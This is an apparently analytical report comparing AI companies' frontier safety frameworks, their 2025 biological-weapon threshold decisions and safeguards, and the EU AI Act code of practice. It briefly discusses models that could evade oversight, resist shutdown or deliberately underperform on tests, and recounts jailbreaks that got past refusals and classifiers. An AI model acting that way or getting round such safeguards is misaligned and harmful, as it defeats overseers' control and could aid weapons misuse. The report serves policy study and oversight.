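Suppose OpenAI has built a model, N, that without safeguards gives a biology novice enough help to create a known pathogen. OpenAI trains N to refuse and reruns its biology tests, and N refuses 98 of 100 dangerous questions. Hired attackers then find a way to reword the questions that gets full answers to 60 of the 100, and OpenAI's monitoring doesn't detect the attack. N is also persuasive enough to have earned a high grade for persuasion in 2023, with or without safeguards.

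Neither rule allows OpenAI to release N as it stands, but if the company fixes just one of the problems, one rule would allow the release and the other would still forbid it.

| Version of N | 2023 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both problems remain | No release, because of persuasion | No release, because the biology safeguards fail |
| OpenAI makes N less persuasive | Release, since the rerun tests put biology at medium | No release, because the biology safeguards still fail |
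| OpenAI blocks the rewording | No release, because of persuasion | Release |

The second row is based on the assumption that OpenAI would have graded N from the rerun tests alone. A careful tester in 2023 might also have counted the attackers' results, and then the two rules would have given the same result. For biology, the 2025 rule is clearly better because it requires OpenAI to look for the weakness that the rerun tests missed. The third row depends on whether persuasion belongs in a rule about catastrophes, and five months later Google DeepMind took the opposite view from OpenAI.

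### Rivals and the Critical threshold

Version 2 added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a poorly protected model. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, announce the change, and share information showing that its own safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

If N still had the rewording problem, its safeguards would stop 40 of 100 reworded requests. Suppose a rival then released an equally capable model that stopped none. Since attackers could already use the rival's less protected model, OpenAI could conclude that N adds little to the overall risk. It could then release N unchanged, provided it announced the adjustment.

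OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that its own safeguards can achieve less when a rival releases a model without comparable ones. The requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but the least careful developer can still determine the minimum level of protection for every company with a similar clause. Anthropic had added such a clause six months earlier.

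A rival's release can also affect the decision without an announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other evidence, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI must announce when it adjusts the safeguards it requires, but the framework does not require an announcement when existing safeguards are found sufficient because the baseline has risen.

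OpenAI had not written the safeguard standard that would end a halt at the Critical threshold, which left it open to the objection that its rule for the most dangerous models was largely a promise to write one later. OpenAI said that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it built one. A halt is a serious default, and nobody could have designed reliable safeguards in 2025 for systems that did not yet exist. But OpenAI itself would write the standard for lifting the halt, and it would do so while a valuable model was on hold.

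### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind continued to organise its framework around Critical Capability Levels. The company tests for them with "early warning evaluations", each of which has an alert threshold below the critical level. Like the buffer in Anthropic's first policy, this gap is meant to prevent a model from reaching the critical level undetected between two rounds of testing. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards.

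The table compares version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (4 February 2025) with versions 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026).

| Part of the rule | February 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Significantly helps an actor with few resources, who becomes substantially more able to cause mass casualties | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Same, plus a lower level for "significant" harm |
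| Cybersecurity | Makes major attacks at least ten times cheaper than with 2024 AI, or drastically cuts the cost of attacking weakly defended organisations | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm, compared with having no generative AI | Same |
| AI research | Progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, for example twice as fast; or full automation at a competitive cost | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates"; or automation of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Same |
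| Manipulation | Absent | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe expected harm | Same |
| Undermining human control | Two exploratory levels | Two levels, for illustration only | One level, with a regular risk assessment |
| Protection against theft, for weapons and cyber | RAND level 2 | RAND level 2 | Level "2+", with more protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals |

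(RAND, an American research organisation, grades the security of model weights by the kind of attacker it should stop.)

The September rewrite removed most of the figures. The new wording is closer to what Google cares about, since cheaper attacks matter only if they lead to more harm. But a tenfold fall in cost is much easier to check than an addition to expected harm "at severe scale", especially when Google does not define "severe". The cyber threshold did become stricter in one way, because Google now compares models with a world without generative AI instead of with the AI of 2024. Help that 2024 models could already give therefore counts towards the threshold.

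Google DeepMind (2025) said it based the manipulation level on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. It called the level exploratory and expected to revise it. It also noted that harm from manipulation develops more slowly than other harms and that society can defend itself, and it treated both points as reasons against burdensome security measures. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, similar facts would be a reason not to track the risk at all. The companies may disagree more about whether this kind of rule should cover slow catastrophes than about manipulation itself.

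Each version treated models that undermine human control differently. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the September update covered models that might try to stop people from shutting them down or modifying them. The February version already had two levels for this risk. A model reached the first if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reached the second if Google still could not rule this out when a monitor read the model's reasoning.

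In February, Google called such monitoring an effective mitigation for models at the first level. By September it was only "one possible mitigation". In April 2026 Google turned the first level into a Tracked Capability Level, a new kind of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Reaching the first level previously had no practical consequences, but a model that reaches it now gets periodic risk assessments, which also cover high-risk uses inside the company. Google removed the second level, for which it had never offered a safeguard beyond future research, so the framework no longer marks the point at which monitoring stops working.

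### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a model card (its name for a system card) for the model. Critics said this violated public commitments Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was updated on 9 May, about six weeks after the model's launch. According to the card, Google publishes one detailed technical report per model family, and the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Under this approach, the public could use a preview before the detailed report on it was published.

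The February framework made a similar distinction. It required a governance body to approve the safety case for a model at a critical level only before "general availability", which Google defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. This left a gap, because a public preview exposes people to much the same misuse as a finished product. In September Google extended the review to all external deployments, and to large-scale internal use of models that reach a critical level for AI research. But it did not promise to publish a model card by the day of release, so the new rule would not have settled the complaint.

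### What Google counts as acceptable risk

Version 3.0 was the first to summarise when Google would accept a model's risk. If a model reaches no critical level, Google accepts the risk automatically. If it reaches one for misuse, the company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have tried to cause such harm. Version 3.0 introduced these conditions with "for example", which made them optional, but version 3.1 dropped those words.

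The standard is still circular, because Google accepts the residual risk of a release when it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk to "an acceptable level". The company says its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of risk assessment is still developing. It also says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". A model should have the recommended level of protection against theft, but Google can accept less if, for instance, its security matches what others apply to similar models. Google has also said since February 2025 that its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, so the move to level 2+ may have required few new measures.

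Rivals matter more in Google's rule than in OpenAI's. In February 2025 Google wrote that whether it adopted the whole framework might depend on other companies adopting similar protocols. By September it had removed that sentence but made rivals' behaviour a factor in each decision. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can count that in favour of releasing its own. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't have to announce that it has done so or stay more protective than the rival.

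Google's later versions also omit the February version's provision for pausing deployment or further development if available safeguards were inadequate. They still block an external release until the company finds the risk acceptable. But they require safeguards against misuse only for external release, so a model at a critical level can stay in development as long as Google considers its protection against theft adequate. OpenAI's framework does specify a point at which development has to stop.

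In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI writing as frontierrisk welcomed the new tracked levels because they trigger a response before a risk becomes severe. The writer criticised the framework for not defining the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm from CBRN weapons, which is all that separates the two thresholds, and found the governance section thin. The February 2025 framework had named the internal councils that might approve a response plan, whereas version 3.1 states only that Google has allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures, so outsiders cannot tell from it who could block a release.

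Version 3.1 also changes the response when a model sets off an alert but is still far from the critical level. Earlier versions suggested adding assessments, but Google can now move the alert threshold instead. This is sensible after a false alarm, but it also lets the company use up its safety buffer without changing any critical level. Alerts do occur in practice. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

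Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google first released the model to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program in autumn 2026. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. The framework allows weaker safeguards for a small private release than for a public one.

The documentation was also far more extensive than the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), assesses the model against the tracked levels and the critical levels for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. It includes independent outside testing for the three kinds of misuse. On AI research, it finds no significant end-to-end acceleration, although AI is automating some parts of the work with people still involved.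 This suggests that Argon is below the first critical level for AI research, which requires progress to accelerate substantially. The current wording of that level gives readers no figure to compare the finding with, whereas the February 2025 wording included Google's example of a doubling over the rate of 2020 to 2024.

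## Biological weapons thresholds in 2025

Between May and August 2025, four developers released models that were unusually good at biology. Each had to decide whether its model could give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and none established that it could. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind switched on extra safeguards anyway because they could not rule this out. xAI also added filters, but concluded that the risk was low.

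| | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Grok 4 (xAI) | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 22 May | 9 July | 17 July | 1 August |
| Threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds obtain, make or use CBRN weapons | None stated in the model card | Meaningfully helps a novice create severe biological harm | Significantly helps an actor with few resources, who becomes substantially more able to cause mass casualties |
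| Baseline | Tools of 2023 | Experts' test scores | Tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
| Trial with novices | Yes, with safeguards off | None reported | Yes, with safeguards on | None reported |
| Conclusion | Could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold | "Low risk" | No definitive evidence, but treated as High | Alert threshold reached, more study needed |

The three written thresholds describe much the same kind of person. Their baselines also predate each model's immediate predecessor, so a model could cross a threshold without improving on that predecessor.

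xAI was slow to publish anything. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) quoted Musk at the launch as calling the model "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything". A week later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that it had come out without a system card. The card now available is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

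### Uplift trials

The most direct evidence came from a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

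| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was acceptable on this test alone, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

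That was a sensible reading of such a small trial, because the true uplift could be 2.8. The range is about 1.4 to 4.4 if the published margins are 95% confidence intervals, and about 1.8 to 3.6 if they are standard deviations among nine people.

Sonnet 4 is a harder case because Anthropic released it under the lighter ASL-2 protections. On the first reading of the margins, its range is about 0.9 to 3.0, which also includes 2.8. The trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

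Two long virology tasks raise a similar doubt. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule the threshold out, a score above 80% would count as evidence that the model had crossed it, and anything in between would require more evaluation. Over five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%. Anthropic observed that Sonnet 4 was below 80%, but only a score below 50% would have ruled the threshold out. Other evidence supported exempting Sonnet 4, including Deloitte's finding that it performed much like Claude Sonnet 3.7 and clearly worse than Opus 4. Still, Anthropic seems to have demanded less certainty before exempting Sonnet 4 than it did for Opus 4.

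Every participant's plan contained critical failures, whether or not they had used Claude. Anthropic calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for the real world, where an attacker needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (practical skill learned through laboratory work) as well as a plan. The experts it surveyed disagreed about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. The company used a probabilistic model to turn scores into an estimate of real-world risk.

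OpenAI's trial was larger but tested something different. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), participants took two one-hour quizzes on producing biological agents, one with only search engines and the other with both search engines and ChatGPT agent. Most of the evidence came from contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. Average scores were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it on one quiz, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it on the other.

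OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect and concluded that the agent did not have one. The published confidence intervals do not rule out a gain of about 15 percentage points on the first quiz. More importantly, the agent had its safeguards on and could refuse to help, so the trial provides little evidence about what the model could do without them. OpenAI reasonably used the trial to check its safeguards and did not treat it as proof that the model was below the threshold.

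### Experts and question sets

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no uplift trial of an unprotected model, so they depended heavily on expert judgement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios and estimated how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model and how much time it would save. The experts thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches at some stages. Their estimates were one of the main reasons Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, but the company did not publish them.

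OpenAI asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent without safeguards. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Its mistakes could still set a semi-experienced person back by months and thousands of dollars. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, found the agent roughly as capable as OpenAI's earlier o3 model, except on tasks that required searching many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

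Deloitte's specialists spent three days testing the Claude models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages but also made critical errors that would have prevented many attackers from succeeding. The three expert assessments therefore broadly agree that each model helped with some steps and failed at others. Whether this help was "significant" or "meaningful" depends on how often the remaining errors would stop a determined amateur, which none of the developers knew.

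Question sets gave more precise numbers but distinguished less well between the models. All four developers used virology questions from SecureBio, in different versions. Anthropic's version included images and required a model to select every correct answer and no wrong ones. Experts averaged 22.1%. Even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, scored higher, so Anthropic considered the test saturated. On OpenAI's version, humans averaged 40%, and every model OpenAI tested scored higher, including the much older GPT-4o.

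xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports scores of 60% and 71% for two versions of Grok 4 on the questions without images. It compares these with the same 22.1% expert average, although that average came from a test with images. It also reports 47% and 44% on a test of finding mistakes in biological protocols, where experts scored 38.4%. xAI describes both results as superhuman, but notes that a high score indicates greater ability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". Other developers added expert assessments or uplift trials for this reason. xAI reports neither for biology, so its card gives little basis for judging how the scores relate to the risk.

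A developer that wanted to declare its model safe could have cited the results from some question sets. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's threshold of 27. Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them on 18, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. ChatGPT agent was the best of OpenAI's models at correcting laboratory protocols but scored below the median expert's 42%.

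### From "shown to be dangerous" to "cannot rule out"

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model that does badly on a rule-out test is clearly below the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and usually requires a trial with people and a much higher pass mark. Many models will do too well to be ruled out but not well enough to be ruled in.

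If Anthropic had required proof of danger, it could have released Opus 4 under ASL-2, because stronger protections would have applied only once uplift reached 5. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, an uplift just below 2.8 was enough to require ASL-3. Anthropic's policy had used this standard since October 2024, but Opus 4 was the first model to which the company applied ASL-3.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reports that within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI went from saying that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities to saying that their most powerful models might have them. Their case for release therefore had to rest on safeguards. The post's author had argued earlier that the companies' tests did not support their original claim. If that is right, the move to relying on safeguards corrected a mistake.

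OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can change its conclusion without a dramatic new result. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* found that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI explained that its previous models were already close to the High threshold, and that several small improvements could together push a model over it. This reasoning avoids judging each new model only against the last one.

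Developers have strong reasons to act before the evidence is complete. An unnecessary classifier blocks some legitimate biology questions and uses extra computing power, but a missing one could contribute to a very large number of deaths. Tests also take longer to interpret as models approach a threshold, as Anthropic found with Opus 4. If a developer waited for proof, attackers might be able to use the model for months before the developer finished its assessment. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence.

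But the same standard also makes the test matter less. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. The biology tests were therefore unlikely to determine whether that model, Opus 4, launched with ASL-3 protections, though they could still have shown that it needed ASL-4 or justified a later return to ASL-2.

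A developer also has less reason to improve a test if it can act on an inconclusive result. Google DeepMind said it needed a more detailed study to determine whether Deep Think had reached the critical level, and it released the model without waiting for one. The safeguards made that defensible. But a model far over the threshold would have been released with the same safeguards as one barely over it, unless a test showed that it had reached the next level.

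When a company doesn't declare that a model has crossed a threshold, it can also become unclear whether the company's other promises apply. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that Opus 4 came out without the detailed warning tests for ASL-4 that the original promise had included. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the next level. A reader of the article asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had never determined that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3. Under the old wording, a model that Anthropic treats as ASL-3 without making that determination might never trigger the duty to prepare for ASL-4.

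### The safeguards behind the decisions

Anthropic's main new protection was a set of classifiers that scanned users' requests and the model's answers in real time. The company trained them on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic later disclosed a gap in their coverage.

Anthropic designed the system mainly to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past both the model's refusals and the classifiers. Anthropic reasoned that weapons work is long and difficult, so an attacker would need help repeatedly, and a single leaked answer would usually achieve little. It also uses slower monitoring to find attacks that the classifiers missed, and rewards outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. It can exempt vetted users from some of the blocking.

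OpenAI built a similar system with two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a reasoning model, which decides whether an answer is safe to show. In testing, the first stage caught 96% of biology-related content. The second caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult test set, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. OpenAI also scans conversations and bans users who try to create a biological threat.

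Sixteen testers with relevant PhDs sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its internal risk thresholds. The company either fixed the problem or decided that the content was permissible. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, and OpenAI patched all of them. These tests showed that the protections could fail and that OpenAI could repair them, but not how many attacks the testers missed. OpenAI acknowledged that new universal jailbreaks might appear after release, but judged the risk "sufficiently minimized" because they would be hard to find, users who tried might lose their accounts, and the company expected to respond quickly. It did not estimate how likely an attacker was to succeed.

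Google DeepMind combined blocking with usage limits, slower monitoring that includes human review, and action against abusive accounts. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed an internal safety case before launch, but the model card has no scores for how well the CBRN safeguards worked. xAI relied on instructing the model to refuse and on filters for biological and chemical weapons. It reports that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of a broad set of harmful requests, even when testers added jailbreaks. Another model graded those answers, and most of the request categories xAI lists were unrelated to biological weapons.

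Several of these precautions required less new work than it might seem because they were already in place or well advanced. Google said its protection against theft already met the level required for a model at the critical threshold. OpenAI had spent more than a year preparing its biological safeguards, and Anthropic had been developing classifiers since 2024. The safeguards are no less valuable for that, but these releases do not show what a developer would do if it could not rule out a threshold and had nothing ready. Anthropic's change to its security rules bears more directly on that question.

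### Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2

Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The standard requires the company to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal model weights. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, according to Anthropic's version history.

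This change is larger than it first appears because of how version 2.2 defines "sophisticated". Insiders are sophisticated, whatever their skill, if they have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. That includes a junior engineer who can ask for an hour's access, while an expert hacker in a department without such access is a basic insider. The standard's main text still lists internal employees among the attackers it covers, but a footnote now excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights.

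Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that stolen weights account for little of the danger from amateurs seeking biological weapons, and that the risk from a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job does not depend on theft either. The first point is plausible because most amateurs could not break into Anthropic, but they could get the model from a more capable thief who had sold or published it. Anthropic warned in its ASL-3 report that stolen weights would let attackers bypass its monitoring and safeguards, giving them the kind of repeated access its threat model depends on.

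Critics noted that the public did not know how many employees were in the excluded group, which might include much of the technical staff. They also noted that criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that cannot withstand a dishonest employee with access may therefore also struggle against organised cybercrime, which ASL-3 still requires it to protect against.

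Anthropic had some protection against such employees. Anyone who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Anthropic was also starting to limit how quickly data could leave its secure systems, which makes it harder to steal files as large as model weights. These measures were among more than 100 new controls. The controls would make theft harder for an insider acting alone, but the revised policy no longer required Anthropic to show that they would stop such an insider.

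The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic's security had met the new standard but not the old one. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security once the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it, so a shortfall before 14 May could have put the company in breach. The timing could also be innocent if Anthropic had met the old standard through temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or had used such measures while it completed a late security review. The change still looks worse than the repairs Anthropic made in October 2024, because it loosened a requirement just before that requirement would first have applied to a released model. The change was not accompanied by any new finding about insiders.

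The argument about who falls within the standard continued in the discussion of a later post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*.

### What later releases add

In May 2025, Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Instead, ASL-3 became the minimum for models that reach Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's February 2026 policy commits it to keep at least ASL-3 protections for these models, whatever its competitors do.

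OpenAI said in the *GPT-5* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice, using almost the same words as it had for ChatGPT agent. A year after the agent's release, the *GPT-5.6 August update* still treated OpenAI's new models as High for biology. That update also gave free users a new default model, so a classification OpenAI had introduced as a precaution for one product now applied to ordinary use of ChatGPT.

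SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, for a later xAI model, still lists the virology test and a multiple-choice test of dual-use knowledge among its biology evaluations. Grok 4 had already far exceeded the expert average on the virology test, so a higher score would add little to what the company knew in 2025.

These later decisions are only weak evidence that the 2025 judgments were right. Newer models are more capable, so a 2026 model could be above a threshold even if Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were below it. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a company can also keep its safeguards indefinitely without learning whether the original model needed them.

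A better check would be to have novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without 2025 models. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic said it had funded longer studies of how laboratory skills and tacit knowledge affect biological risk. If such studies found little uplift, the ASL-3 safeguards would probably have been unnecessary for Opus 4, but Anthropic would still have been right to apply them on the evidence it had in May 2025. If they found substantial uplift, the more troubling decision would be releasing Sonnet 4 without those safeguards.

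## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The biology decisions of 2025 were based on company policies, which the companies could rewrite at will. On 10 July that year, the European Commission published a code of practice that applies a similar kind of rule but is backed by a regulator. Independent experts drafted the code to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Of its three chapters, only the one on safety and security deals with catastrophic risks.

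### Which models the Act covers

The Safety and Security chapter is for companies whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

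Engineers often estimate training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens it is 1.02 × 10^25, and the developer has to notify the Commission. The developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities do not present one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

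The drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the compute threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

### What signing changes

The Act's duties apply to every company in this class, whether or not it signs the code. Each must evaluate its models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep its models secure. Signing is one way to show compliance. According to AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways.

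*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. The Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act but not simply for departing from the code. Under Article 101, it must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole code, along with some smaller companies. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer had signed by then.

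Meta, which refused to sign the code, must still comply with the AI Act, but it does not have to use the code's method of deciding whether a model is safe enough.

### From a list of risks to a decision

A provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) first writes a framework, much like the ones companies had published since 2023. The framework sets out the provider's risk tiers, the safeguards each tier will require, and an estimate of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The provider must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Within five business days of approving it, the provider must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers.

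The provider next identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has signed the code, so it has to assess persuasion, nuclear and radiological risks for the AI Office, although its own framework no longer sets thresholds for them. The provider also has to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. It then has to write scenarios showing how each systemic risk could lead to harm.

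To analyse the risks, the provider tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers have to draw out at least as much ability from the model as the attackers in the scenarios could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The code also requires that they have enough time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. Qualified outsiders must run tests too, unless the provider searches early and cannot find any. The provider may give its risk estimate in words instead of numbers, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

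The provider then compares the results with its tiers. For the four compulsory risks, tiers must be measurable and essentially "be defined in terms of model capabilities". At least one must be a tier "that has not been reached by the model", so that a provider doesn't run out of thresholds as its models improve. The provider also has to explain why its tiers and criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

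The comparison has to include a safety margin that allows for improvements to the model after testing, tests that miss some of its ability, and attackers who get around the safeguards.

The hypothetical model M shows why the margin can matter. In its trial, novices succeeded 2.5 times as often with M as without it. Suppose its developer sets one tier at a twofold increase and the next at a fivefold increase. The estimate of 2.5 puts M in the first tier, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 4.9, so the trial only just excludes the second. M might also improve after release. A careful developer would run a larger trial or prepare the second tier's safeguards early.

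M's classifier raises a similar problem. In testing it let through 4% of dangerous requests, which kept the added risk just under the developer's limit. If real attackers got 10% through, the added risk would be 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. M met its developer's own rule, but a developer that had to allow for clever attackers would struggle to justify releasing it. The code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so the developer could also choose a very small one.

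The provider may develop, sell or use a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". This condition also covers the provider's own use of the model. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model, keep it off the market or recall it.

Unlike the company frameworks, the code has no clause that lets a provider weaken its safeguards because a rival has released something more dangerous. Its only similar concession is that a provider need not meet the commitment to secure a model against theft if that model is less capable than one anyone can already download.

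### The Model Report

Before it sells the model, the provider has to write a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify the decision that the risks are acceptable, detail the safety margins and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also contains the test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which makes it harder for a provider to show only its best examples.

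The report is due by the day the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it first sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The provider generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

If a preview counts as placing a model on the market, the AI Office should not have to wait as long for a report under the code as the public did for the one on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Providers have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

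### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the code, providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to define it in advance, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code sets no maximum probability of a disaster and no minimum standard for a classifier. The Seoul commitments also left the limit to each company.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the EU's rules let the AI Office see a provider's reasoning and challenge it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that the Act arranges in order of severity: the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and then request changes. Under Article 93, the Commission may request new safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.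 A provider can offer its own remedies during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding.

If a provider set its first biological tier so high that only a model able to build a weapon unaided would reach it, it would not break any numerical limit in the code. But the AI Office could ask why a model just below that tier would be acceptable, and the provider would have to give a reason beyond having chosen the tier itself. The AI Office could also run its own tests. These powers make the code more demanding than a company policy with the same wording, although the AI Office would usually be challenging a model already on the market, since the code does not require its approval before release.

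The drafters worried about the office's capacity for such work. They supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the full team implementing the Act to 200. They warned that slow hiring and government pay would make it hard to attract the experts it needed.

### Models similar to one already assessed

The code sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out or have gone through the full assessment. The provider also needs enough information about how the reference model works, and there must be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

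The new model qualifies if the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and it scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities. The provider can ignore small improvements that do not materially increase the risk. The new model must also have no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make it materially more dangerous.

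| Duty | Other models | Similarly safe or safer models |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Required unless the provider cannot find qualified testers | Not required |
| Free access for outside testers after release | Required | Not required |
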